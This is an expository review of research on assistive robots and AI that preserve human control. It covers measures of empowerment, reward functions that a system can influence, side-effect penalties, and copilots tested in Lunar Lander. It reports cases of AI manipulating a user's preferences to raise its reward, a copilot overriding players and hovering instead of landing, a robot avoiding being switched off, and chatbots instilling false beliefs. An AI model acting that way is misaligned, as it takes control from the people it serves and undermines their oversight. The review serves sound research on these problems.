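Even a model that predicted approval perfectly would reward taking control away if people approved of that. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* mentions proposals to adjust how aggressively a robot assists based on the user's satisfaction. This protects autonomy only if people become less satisfied when they lose control. The dial experiment by Collier and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they do, since people sometimes chose full robot steering even though it made them feel less in control.

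The largest study of this question, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), concerns chatbots, not robots. It used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could give someone false beliefs, make value judgements for them, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

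They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. But users gave much lower ratings when there were signs that they had actually acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot wrote and then regretting it. They still gave high ratings when there were signs that they had come to believe something false, presumably because they had not noticed.

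These results do not show that people like losing control. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. The low ratings after harm also partly result from the method, because the software often detected harm from the user's regret. Sharma and colleagues do not count deference as disempowering if it fits the person's values, so someone who is happy for a robot to choose the angle of the fork would not count as disempowered.

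They also tested a *preference model*, the kind of learned reward that companies use to train chatbots. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 artificial requests designed to invite disempowering answers, then selected the answers the model rated highest. These were about as disempowering as answers chosen at random. The model therefore neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers.

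Ratings may protect people better from a robot's abrupt intrusions than from gradual ones, because a person is more likely to notice a fork arriving too early than a chatbot slowly changing their mind. Ratings would probably miss a gradual loss such as getting out of the habit of deciding what to eat. Timing also matters, because a rating given right after dinner records whether the meal went smoothly, and only a later one could record regret at having had no say in it.

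### When the robot can change what people prefer

Ratings are an even less reliable guide if the robot can influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that the system's actions can change the person's reward function. In the paper's example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. Showing him nothing earns 0. Over three steps, converting him earns a total of 100, so a system trained on his ratings at each moment will do it.

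The same arithmetic applies to a feeding robot. A person might rate a meal at 5 when they choose every bite. If the robot chooses instead, they might rate the first three meals at −10, then get used to it and rate each later meal at 8 because it takes less effort. Over 10 meals, leaving the choice to the person earns 50 and taking over earns 26. Over 30 meals, the totals are 150 and 186. A robot with a horizon of more than 18 meals therefore earns more reward by taking over and continuing until the person stops minding. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for preferences that can change once and not change back. If the average rating after the change is higher than any the system could earn without it, causing the change is the best policy over a long enough horizon.

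A short horizon would stop this robot from taking over, but it would also leave out later harms, such as those from serving dessert first at every meal. Another option is to judge everything by the preferences the person ends up with. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Using the final preferences makes matters worse here, since the three meals the person hated now count as 8 each, and taking over scores higher within four meals.

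Judging everything by the person's original preferences would keep the robot from taking over, but it would also cause what Carroll and colleagues call *lock-in*. If the person later finds choosing every bite exhausting and sincerely wants to let the robot choose, the robot will still act on their original preferences.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules, and all of them either allow influence that people would object to or restrict the system too much. The most cautious rule allows a behaviour only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every preference they might come to have. For Bob, only doing nothing qualifies. Ratings alone cannot determine which changes are acceptable. A person might hate the first three sessions of physiotherapy with a robot and be glad of all the later ones. Their ratings would be the same as those for the meals, but most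 people would call the physiotherapy good help.

This work consists of proofs and small invented examples, and it does not show how much a real robot would change anyone's preferences. It does suggest that, as a precaution, a designer could let ratings shape how the robot brings the fork but change who starts each bite only when the person asks. The designer would still have to check that the robot responds promptly to a nod, because slow responses could make nodding tiresome and lead people to ask for the automatic setting.

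## How can a person's freedom to act be measured?

People sometimes give high ratings to help that takes decisions away from them, so ratings cannot measure how much freedom they have left. Several research groups have tried to calculate it, either from what a person could do in a given situation or from what they actually do. These measures give the same result when the controls are reliable and the person uses all their options equally often, but they differ when the person has strong habits, the controls are unreliable, or some of the options are ones nobody would want.

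### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) defined empowerment in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, using an idea from the theory of communication. The capacity of a telephone line is the most information it could carry if the caller used it as well as possible. Klyubin and colleagues treat the world as the line. A person's action goes in at one end, and the state of the world some steps later comes out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

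E(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here A is an action or a sequence of n actions, S′ is the state n steps later, and I is the mutual information between them in bits. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing between the actions.

Suppose all four doors are open. The wheelchair user can end up in the kitchen or the garden, or stay in the room by steering at door A, which is too narrow for the chair. If they steer at each door a quarter of the time, they reach the garden half the time, and their action carries 1.5 bits of information about where they end up. If they use doors C and D half as often as A and B, the three results are equally likely and the information rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. This is the maximum, and it is the person's empowerment. With only B and C open, they can still reach the kitchen, reach the garden or stay put, so their empowerment is again 1.58 bits.

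Salge and colleagues explain that empowerment concerns how someone could affect the world, and that the choice of actions that gives the maximum is only part of the calculation, so nobody has to act that way in practice. Computing empowerment requires a list of the person's possible actions and a model of what each one leads to, given how the robot behaves. It does not require knowing the person's goals or habits.

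The designer also has to choose a horizon, which is the number of steps ahead that the calculation covers. In an earlier example, the person needed six steps to steer out of the room. Their empowerment over which room they are in is 0 bits with a horizon of five steps and 1.58 bits with a horizon of six. A horizon that suits quick drivers would therefore score a slow driver as having no freedom. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes actions. In the example, a horizon of one step would be enough if "leave by door B" were a single action.

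The measurement also depends on which states count as different. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left hand or the right leads to the same state if only the page matters, but to different states if the feeling in each hand matters too. Their definition uses whatever the person can sense. An assistive robot has no access to what the person senses, so later work uses the state of the world as the robot represents it.

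For simplicity, the next examples leave out the option of staying in the room. Two reliable doors then give 1 bit of empowerment. If the chair goes through the wrong door one time in ten, this falls to 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

### What the person actually does

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses a different quantity, *effective empowerment*, which a robot can estimate from records of how it and the person behave. It is

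E[Σ γᵗ · I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)]

where aₜ is the person's action at step t, sₜ is the state at that step and s⁺ is a state at a random later time. The closer γ is to 1, the further ahead that time tends to be. The formula has no maximum in it, because it uses the person's own policy.

Someone with two reliable doors, one to the garden and one to the kitchen, has 1 bit of empowerment. If they take the garden door 90% of the time, their effective empowerment is only 0.47 bits, the entropy of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. If they always take the garden door, it falls to 0 bits because of their habit, even though they are still free to use the kitchen door. A robot that then locked the kitchen door would reduce their empowerment from 1 bit to 0 but leave their effective empowerment unchanged. Empowerment therefore counts doors a person never pushes, as Berlin wanted, while effective empowerment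 is close to Hobbes's view that only the door they push matters.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents measuring actual behaviour as an advantage, because the robot then concentrates on states the person wants to reach. Someone who never goes into the boiler cupboard loses little if the robot parks in front of it. But a person who forgets where they were going and picks one of two doors at random scores 1 bit, more than someone who knows which door they want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, observe that actions must be random to carry as much information as possible, and that people pursuing a goal tend to avoid random actions.

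The robot also has to observe the person's actions. This is easy with a joystick, but *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* lists this requirement as a main limitation because many human actions are hard to observe.

### Measures based on where the person ends up

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, propose three simpler measures. All of them assume that the person follows their usual policy:

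- *Discrete choice* is the number of different states the person might be in after n steps.
- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the person's state after n steps, H(Sₜ₊ₙ | sₜ).
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the person's next action, H(π(a | s)).

For a wheelchair user who steers toward each of the four open doors a quarter of the time, discrete choice is 3, entropic choice is 1.5 bits and immediate choice is 2 bits. Immediate choice is higher than entropic choice because it treats doors C and D as different options and also counts steering toward door A. It rests on the assumption that no two actions lead to the same state. Franzmeyer and colleagues say this is often true when someone is moving around, but it is false in this room.

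In a simulated grid where a software "leader" moved at random, all three measures were higher in open areas than near walls, and lowest in a dead end. Discrete and entropic choice are easier to use than empowerment because they can be estimated from records of where the person goes, without a simulator or a list of the person's possible actions.

However, entropic choice counts noise as choice. If a loose wheel sends the chair through either door at random, however the person moves the joystick, the person has 1 bit of entropic choice and no empowerment. Unlike mutual information, entropic choice doesn't subtract the uncertainty that remains once the person's action is known. That uncertainty is zero when each action has only one possible result. When a robot is present, Franzmeyer and colleagues calculate entropic choice given the robot's actions, so the robot cannot raise the score just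 by acting at random, but the loose wheel still can. Discrete choice is even more sensitive to noise, because a result with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as a likely one.

Du and colleagues wanted a measure they could compute quickly enough for experiments with real people. Their program simulates many random futures and computes the variance of the end states, which is the average squared distance from their mean. If two end points are equally likely and 1 metre apart, each is 0.5 metres from the mean, so the variance is 0.25. If they are 10 metres apart, the variance is 25, although empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

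Adding an option can lower the variance. If two equally likely end points are 10 metres apart, adding a third halfway between them and making all three equally likely reduces the variance from 25 to 16.7, while empowerment rises from 1 bit to 1.58. The variance also depends on the units, so recording positions in centimetres instead of metres multiplies it by 10,000. A designer who combined the position of a wheelchair with the angle of its footrest would have to decide how many degrees to treat as equal to a metre.

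Du and colleagues call their measure a coarse proxy and say it assumes the noise is small and the same everywhere. They compared it with the known empowerment of a simulated pendulum, and both were highest when the pendulum was upright. The measure may work well in tasks where being able to move further usually means having more options, which isn't the case in a home where the bathroom is next to the bedroom and the garage is far away.

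### Goal-attainment power

None of these measures takes into account whether a person can get what they want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, begin with a list of goals that a person might have. For each goal g, they ask how likely the person would be to attain it if they tried. The answer, C(g, s), is

- 1 if the goal already holds in state s
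- 0 if the episode has ended without it
- γ times the average of C(g, s′) over possible next states s′ otherwise.

C is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. The person's power in state s is

power(s) = log₂ Σ C(g, s)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals and ζ, which is greater than 1, sets how much reliability matters. With ζ = 2, no discounting and two doors that each work 90% of the time, power is log₂(0.81 + 0.81) = 0.70 bits, compared with 0.53 bits of empowerment. If both doors always work, each measure gives 1 bit. In general, someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power.

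Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from conditions, or *axioms*, that they think a measure of power should satisfy. Four of them are fairly uncontroversial:

- The names of the goals make no difference.
- Power rises smoothly as any goal becomes easier to attain.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two situations does not affect which one ranks higher.
- Adding an unattainable goal changes nothing.

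Together, these imply that power depends on a sum with one term for each goal. Each term is the same increasing function f of that goal's attainability.

The fifth axiom is that power rises if some attainability moves from a harder goal to an easier one, which makes f curve upwards. The sixth is that if every goal becomes less attainable by the same factor, for example because of a delay, the ranking of situations by power stays the same. Only f(C) = C^ζ, up to a constant, satisfies all six. The seventh axiom is that power in unrelated areas of life adds up, which requires the logarithm. For example, someone who can choose between two doors and also between four radio stations has eight combinations, and their power should be 1 + 2 = 3 bits.

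The fifth axiom is the most open to dispute. Suppose a person can reach the kitchen 90% of the time and the garden 50% of the time, which gives them a power of log₂ 1.06 = 0.08 bits. If the robot raises the chance of reaching the kitchen to 100% but lets the chance of reaching the garden fall to 40%, the person's power rises to log₂ 1.16 = 0.21 bits. Heitzig and Potham justify the axiom on the grounds that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes should count as more powerful than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. That is plausible, but a person who can usually get to the kitchen already may care more about getting to the garden.

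The axioms do not fix ζ. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, partly because it makes the values of power symmetric around 0. With k possible outcomes, power is then log₂ k bits under full control, 0 if the outcome is certain whatever the person does, and −log₂ k if the outcome is pure chance. But Heitzig and Potham also require every state, including the present one, to belong to at least one goal, so power can never be negative. The symmetry argument therefore relies on a negative value that their full definition excludes.

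### Errors by the person and errors by the machine

The table gives four of the measures, in bits, for a single trip to either the kitchen or the garden. The person wants to go to each place half the time, except in the second row. Goal-attainment power uses ζ = 2, no discounting and no goal of staying put.

| Situation | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Entropic choice | Goal-attainment power |
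|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything works, but the person picks the garden 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 |
| The chair takes the wrong door 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.70 |
| A tremor moves the joystick the wrong way 10% of the time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| The chair picks a door at random | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| The robot always drives to the garden | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

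Suppose a wheelchair's faulty steering and a user's tremor lead to the wrong room equally often. If the robot treats each joystick movement as the person's action, only the faulty steering lowers empowerment. The chair still follows the joystick exactly when the person has a tremor, so the tremor counts as control. Goal-attainment power is the same in both cases because it starts from what the person is trying to do, but the robot's model of the person has to include the tremor, so someone must measure it first.

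The model of the person can also account for how hard it is to choose. Suppose a feeding robot offers a menu to a person who is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, where the dish they want is worth 1 and the others 0. They pick the right dish 60% of the time from a menu of six, but only 28% of the time from a menu of twenty. Going from six dishes to twenty lowers their power from 1.09 bits to 0.65 but raises their empowerment from 2.58 bits to 4.32. Heitzig and Potham calculate that power peaks when the number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), or roughly six in this case.

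Goal-attainment power can be the same in two cases where empowerment differs. If the chair takes the wrong door 10% of the time, empowerment is 0.53 bits. If it stalls 10% of the time instead, empowerment is 0.9 bits, because whenever the chair moves, the door it takes shows which one the person chose. Power for a single trip is 0.70 bits in both cases, even though many people would rather be stuck in the room than end up in the wrong place.

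It can also count luck as power. With staying in the room added as a goal, as Heitzig and Potham require, two reliable doors give log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. A person whom the robot always drives to the garden has log₂ 2 = 1 bit, because they are already in the room and will soon be in the garden. If all the doors were shut, they would have 0 bits. The robot has therefore raised their measured power by one bit by taking away their only choice, although a calculation that also covered later steps might count the loss. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes that a measure of power should reflect steering and not luck. It finds that empowerment meets this requirement, but criticizes empowerment for not measuring what people can still attain by their own standards.

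None of the four measures distinguishes steering from being driven on request. If a spoken "garden, please" works as reliably as the joystick, it carries the same information and attains the same goals. To reflect a person's wish to steer for themselves, a measure would need to include a goal such as "reach the garden by my own steering", and only goal-attainment power can do that.

### Trivial options and missing goals

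Klyubin and colleagues recognised that empowerment counts useless abilities. In their example, an animal in total darkness can produce a flash that it can see, and this ability raises its empowerment whether or not the flash is useful.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how large this effect can be. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One robot lets them flip any of seven useless switches but blocks all four goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which gives them 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. A second robot freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal for certain. The person then has log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits, because they can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or none at all. These figures count the whole sequence of states. Counting only the final state, as Klyubin and colleagues did, gives 6 bits with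 the first robot and 2.3 with the second, so empowerment is still higher with the robot that blocks every goal. Goal-attainment power is 2 bits with the second robot but has no finite value with the first, because every goal is unattainable.

A list of goals avoids this problem, but the measure then depends on how someone writes the list. If the list contains "kitchen" and "garden", two reliable doors give 1 bit. If it divides the garden into eight spots, each of which the person can reach, the same doors give log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, and most of the person's power seems to lie in the garden. If it leaves out the kitchen, a robot can lock the kitchen door without reducing the person's measured power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of list could distort the measure or allow manipulation, and they describe an alternative in which every state is a goal, though every pattern of the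 seven switches would then be a goal too.

The two approaches are still related. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if the goals on the list don't overlap, high goal-attainment power guarantees a minimum level of empowerment. With two goals that are each attainable 90% of the time, empowerment must be at least 0.53 bits. High empowerment doesn't guarantee high goal-attainment power, however, as the example of the switches shows. They also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and ranked the states by both measures. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Every outcome in these environments was a possible goal, so none of the options was trivial. Many options in a real home are trivial, so the two rankings could differ more there.

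Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a check that uses records of real trips instead of a model of the person. If p is the share of trips on which someone gets what they wanted, and q is the share they would get by chance, the trips carry at least

p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

bits of information about the person's goals. For a wheelchair user who has four equally likely destinations and reaches the right one 90% of the time, this is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. If they did no better than chance, it would be 0. But if they never reached the right place, it would be 0.42 bits, since always going wrong is also informative. Anyone using the formula should therefore look at the success rate as well. They also need to know where the person wanted to go on each trip, which usually means asking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend this number for monitoring a robot but not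 for training it, because a robot rewarded for a measurement has a reason to corrupt it.

### Penalties for closing off options

Research on side effects uses similar mathematics for a different purpose. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, reduce a robot's reward when its actions make other states harder to reach. Their penalty, *relative reachability*, is

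d = (1/N) · Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

The sum runs over all N states s. R(x; s) is how easily the robot could get from x to s, where 1 means it is certain to get there without delay and 0 means it never could. The baseline is a comparison state, such as the one that would have resulted had the robot done nothing.

If we count only the chair's position, the room with four doors has three states. A robot that permanently wrecks door B makes one of them unreachable, so d = 1/3. But if it bolts the door and can unbolt it at any time, then without discounting d = 0, because the robot could still open the door and push the chair through. The person is equally locked out in both cases, but d differs because relative reachability measures which states the robot can reach, not which ones the person can reach.

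The choice of baseline can also give the robot an incentive to interfere with the person. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated worlds, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a diner. If the penalty compares the current state with the starting state, the robot gets a higher reward for taking the sushi off the belt, since eating it is irreversible. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive, because the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway.

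Turner and colleagues' *attainable utility preservation* replaces the states with a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the robot estimates the total reward it could earn after taking action a, written Qᵢ(s, a), and after doing nothing, Qᵢ(s, ∅). Its reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The idea is that a robot that stays able to pursue many rewards will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if that one isn't in the set. In tests with software in small grid worlds, as few as five random reward functions were enough to prevent side effects.

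The vertical bars mean that the robot is penalized for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Turner and colleagues chose this design because a robot that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that behavior.

Heitzig and Potham describe their C as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility, but they calculate it for the person rather than the robot. Suppose a robot could earn 4 from a reward for being in the kitchen and 6 from a reward for being in the garden. Freeing a stuck garden door would raise the garden figure to 9, and jamming the door would lower it to 3. With λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' tests, the penalty is 0.67 × 3/10 = 0.2 whether the robot lets the person out or shuts them in.

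## Does rewarding a robot for a person's control help that person?

Robots rewarded for a person's control have freed simulated people from behind blocks, and software with a similar reward has helped real people land a spacecraft in a computer game. In both tests, having more room to move also made the goal easier to reach, which is not always true when a robot helps someone at home. The software in the game was also rewarded for landing in the right place. When the reward for control was too large, the software kept the spacecraft in the air.

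### A replacement for Asimov's laws

In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, robots follow three laws. A robot must not injure a person or let one come to harm, must obey orders unless that breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) object that robots cannot reliably tell what "harm" covers, and that even people argue about it in court. They propose that a robot instead keep three quantities high, each a form of empowerment.

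The person's empowerment replaces Asimov's first law of robotics. In one simulation, a laser beam bars a person's way, but the robot can stand in the beam unharmed. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands beside the person and gets in the way. A robot rewarded for the person's empowerment would therefore block the beam and keep its distance from the person, without needing a specific rule about lasers.

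If the robot is far away, its exact position makes no difference to the person's empowerment, so rewarding that empowerment gives the robot no incentive to return. Salge and Polani therefore add *transfer empowerment*, the most information the person's actions could pass to the robot's sensors, as a stand-in for obedience. A robot can raise it by staying where the person can affect it and responding to each gesture the same way every time. The response may not be the one the person wanted, but the person can learn it and use the gesture as a command.

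The robot's own empowerment replaces a self-protection rule, since a broken robot cannot affect anything. It can conflict with transfer empowerment, because the more the person controls where the robot goes, the less the robot controls its own movement.

A designer who uses all three quantities has to decide how much weight to give each. If the person's empowerment always came first, the robot would almost never act on the other two, because some action can nearly always raise the person's empowerment a little. A weighted sum avoids this, but Salge and Polani have no rule for choosing the weights. They suspect that a working, responsive robot matters only because it increases people's empowerment in the long run. If so, a robot that looked far enough ahead wouldn't need the other two quantities. But the computation grows very quickly with the number of steps, and their examples look only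 two or three steps ahead. Such a robot might stop someone falling into a pit but would miss harm that builds up slowly.

Their evidence comes from simulations meant to show that the idea can work. They also describe a physical robot that followed a person around obstacles, but its developers had programmed it to follow, and it was protecting its own empowerment rather than the person's.

### Freeing a trapped person

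Du and colleagues turned the proposal into a reward for an assistant:

reward = general reward + c × the person's empowerment

The general reward covers things that don't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much the person's empowerment counts.

The first test used a simulated grid of squares. A person heads straight for a goal, but heavy blocks stand in the way. The robot can shift a block to a neighbouring free square, and it sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. To estimate empowerment, the program simulates 1,000 random paths and takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of different end states. If two blocks pin the person in a corner, every path ends where it began, so empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If shifting one block lets the paths end in eight different states, empowerment rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

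For comparison, another robot inferred the goal from the person's movements. Its list of candidate goals contained either two squares or every square in the grid. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table shows how often the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in brackets.

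| What the robot did | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Inferred the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Raised the person's empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
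| Raised the variance of the end states | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
| Knew the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference worked better when the robot's list of possible goals was short and correct. In the centre of the grid, the person then needed 2.57 steps on average, compared with 4.8 when the robot raised their empowerment. But these averages leave out failed trials, so the average of 2.27 steps for the robot with the longest list covers only the half of its trials in which it did no harm.

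Each failure began when the robot was wrong or unsure about the goal and put a block on top of it. The person walked up to the block and waited. Waiting gave the robot no further evidence about where they wanted to go, so the two stayed there until time ran out. A robot rewarded for empowerment would move the block, because someone standing next to it has more places to go once it is gone. Du and colleagues suggest that a robot could infer the goal first and switch to raising empowerment if the person gets stuck.

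The comparison may understate how well goal inference can work. Someone who walks up to a block and stays there is giving good evidence that the goal is underneath, and a robot with a better model of people could use that evidence. Zurek and colleagues' method, which checks whether any listed goal explains the person's movements, might also have revealed that both candidate goals were wrong. The paper by Du and colleagues only outlines how its goal-inference robot updated its beliefs, and one of the conference's reviewers asked exactly how it did so.

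Another reviewer pointed out that in both of the paper's test worlds, being able to reach more states directly raises the chance of reaching the goal. For someone boxed in by blocks, almost any freedom is useful. The grid results therefore show that the reward works when a person is trapped, but they are weak evidence about whether it helps someone who can already go anywhere and needs one particular thing done, such as getting a book from a high shelf.

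### A copilot for a difficult game

Du and colleagues then tested the idea on Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags using a main engine and two side thrusters. Most people find it very hard because the lander moves fast and tips over easily.

A software copilot shared the controls. It saw the lander's position, speed and tilt, and the player's last 20 commands, but not the flags. It let the player's command through unless it estimated that the command was much worse than the best one available.

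Du and colleagues based the copilot's bonus on variance, their faster substitute for empowerment. At each state, the program simulates ten flights with random commands and computes the variance of the lander's end positions. It multiplies the variance by the constant c and adds the result to the copilot's reward. They settled on c = 0.001 after trying values from 0.00001 to 10.

Before recruiting people, they used four simulated pilots, each a damaged version of an expert program that landed 58.2% of the time. The table gives the percentage of successful landings with the best copilot for each pilot.

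| Simulated pilot | Alone | Copilot without the bonus | Copilot with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no commands | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last command 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Gives a wrong command 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never fires the main engine | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The bonus helped most with the pilot that gave wrong commands, which is the closest of the four to a person with a tremor. That pilot did slightly worse with the copilot that had no bonus than it did alone. With the pilot that gave no commands, the copilot with the bonus still landed almost one game in ten, so a successful landing does not prove that the player was in control.

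### Twenty real players

In the user study, 20 people aged 21 to 49 practised for 25 games and then played 50 games with each copilot. Du and colleagues varied which copilot came first, because people might improve with practice. They did not tell players how the copilots differed. Each copilot had already trained for 500 games with the simulated pilot that repeats its commands, and it kept learning as the person played.

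Players landed 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one that had the bonus. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0001). According to Du and colleagues, the copilot with the bonus slowed the lander and kept it steady, which gave people time to steer, while the ordinary copilot let the lander build up too much speed and sometimes took over and crashed it.

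Du and colleagues report no success rate for unaided players, so we cannot tell how much either copilot helped compared with playing alone. One reviewer also doubted that the copilots had learned much from the players, since 50 games is few compared with the 500 they had already trained on. Comparing them with copilots that stopped learning before the study would have settled this.

Players also rated the copilots from 1 to 7, where 7 meant strong agreement:

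| Statement | With the bonus | Without it | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control over the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful commands | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| The copilot improved my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.032 | 0.21 |

A survey with many questions will sometimes produce a low p-value by chance, so the p-values need to be corrected. This survey asked seven questions about each copilot, so the correction multiplies each p-value by seven, and 0.025 becomes 0.175. After the correction, only the p-value for the statement about the task being easier is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

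The gain in players' sense of control is therefore uncertain. At 1.1 points, it was the largest gap in the table, but 20 people may have been too few to confirm it. Salge and Polani mention an earlier experiment in which people found a control task more frustrating when their empowerment was low, which gives some reason to expect a real effect. But players still leaned towards agreeing that the copilot with the bonus overrode useful commands. Their comments suggest that it steadied the lander by giving them less control over the side thrusters, a change that most of them could use to their advantage.

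### Why a larger bonus stops the landing

A lander can move in many directions while it is high above the ground, but it can't move once it has touched down. The bonus therefore favours staying in the air, and c determines whether the reward for landing outweighs it.

Suppose landing earns 100, running out of time earns −100, and a game lasts at most 1,000 steps. The variance is 50 at every step in the air, and landing takes 300 steps. With c = 0.001 and no discount, landing earns a total of 100 + 0.001 × 50 × 300 = 115, while hovering until the end earns −100 + 0.001 × 50 × 1,000 = −50. With c = 0.01, landing earns 250 and hovering earns 400. Hovering becomes the better policy when c rises above about 0.006.

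Du and colleagues saw the copilot override the player and hover when c, the weight on the bonus, was too high. A reviewer had worried that the bonus would reward the copilot for preventing the landing the player was attempting.

The bonus can reward taking control from the player because it depends only on the state of the lander. The simulated flights use random commands sent straight to the engines, without checking whether the copilot would let those commands through if the player gave them. A copilot that ignored every command and hovered would get the same bonus as one that hovered because the player asked it to. To measure the player's own control, the program would have to simulate the player's commands passing through the copilot.

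The copilot with the bonus stayed useful because it was also rewarded for landing between the flags, so the experiment did not test empowerment alone. Du and colleagues say that a copilot with this landing reward will try to infer the goal from the player's commands, even without a list of candidates. The Lunar Lander experiment therefore tested whether a bonus for the player's control improves an assistant that also has a reason to infer the goal. A home robot would need a similar reward, and nobody can write one without knowing what kind of task the person wants done.

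### When traffic looks like freedom

A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues asked what the variance bonus would do on a wheelchair. If a street is 10 metres wide and the chair always reaches the other side at a pedestrian crossing, the variance of its final position there is 0. If traffic stops it halfway across half the time away from the crossing, it ends up 5 or 10 metres from the starting kerb, and the variance is 6.25. The wheelchair would therefore earn a larger variance bonus for crossing in traffic.

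True empowerment would not rise, because where the chair ends up depends on the cars and not on the person. Du and colleagues accept this criticism. The grid experiment also shows a smaller drawback of using variance in place of empowerment. People took more steps to reach the goal, and in 1% of the corner trials they did not reach it, because the robot sometimes blocked it. The conference knew of these limits when it accepted the paper as a promising step tested on simple problems.

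### Learning what a person's commands mean

In 2026, Heitzig and Potham still called it a hypothesis that focusing on human empowerment would make AI systems safe and beneficial. Later experiments with human operators tested related rewards, but each experiment measured something different.

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, rewarded an interface for the information between a person's command and the change that followed:

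I(command; before, after) = H(command) − H(command | before, after)

where "before" and "after" are the states on either side of the command. The aim was to learn what someone's signals mean without asking what they want, which could help people who control a device through muscle or brain signals.

Twelve people tried to move a cursor to a target using a mouse whose movements the software had rotated by a random angle. After every ten attempts, the software computed the score and tried another angle. In under half an hour, it found angles that let people reach the target much faster than random ones did. Across people and angles, the score and performance had a rank correlation of 0.87.

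The software tended to settle on either no rotation or a 180° rotation, which made the cursor move right when people pushed the mouse left. People could adapt to this reversal fairly easily, but it is an odd result for a method meant to find intuitive controls.

Reddy and colleagues wanted to reward influence and penalise commands that are erratic in a given situation, since people make more errors with a confusing device. But the penalty cancels out when the two parts of their reward are added together. Suppose a person uses four keys equally often and each key has a different effect. The score is 2 bits whether the keys are in a sensible order or scrambled. A confusing device scores lower only if it changes the mix of commands people give or stops some commands from having a visible effect, as when the cursor gets stuck at the edge of the screen, which happened to some people in the study.

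Reddy and colleagues also applied the score to records from earlier experiments, including one with a Lunar Lander copilot. In that experiment, contrary to their expectations, players did worse when their commands had more effect on the next moment. The copilot prevented crashes by ignoring many commands, and a player who had not crashed could still affect where the lander went later. When the researchers instead measured influence over the end of the game, higher scores went with better results.

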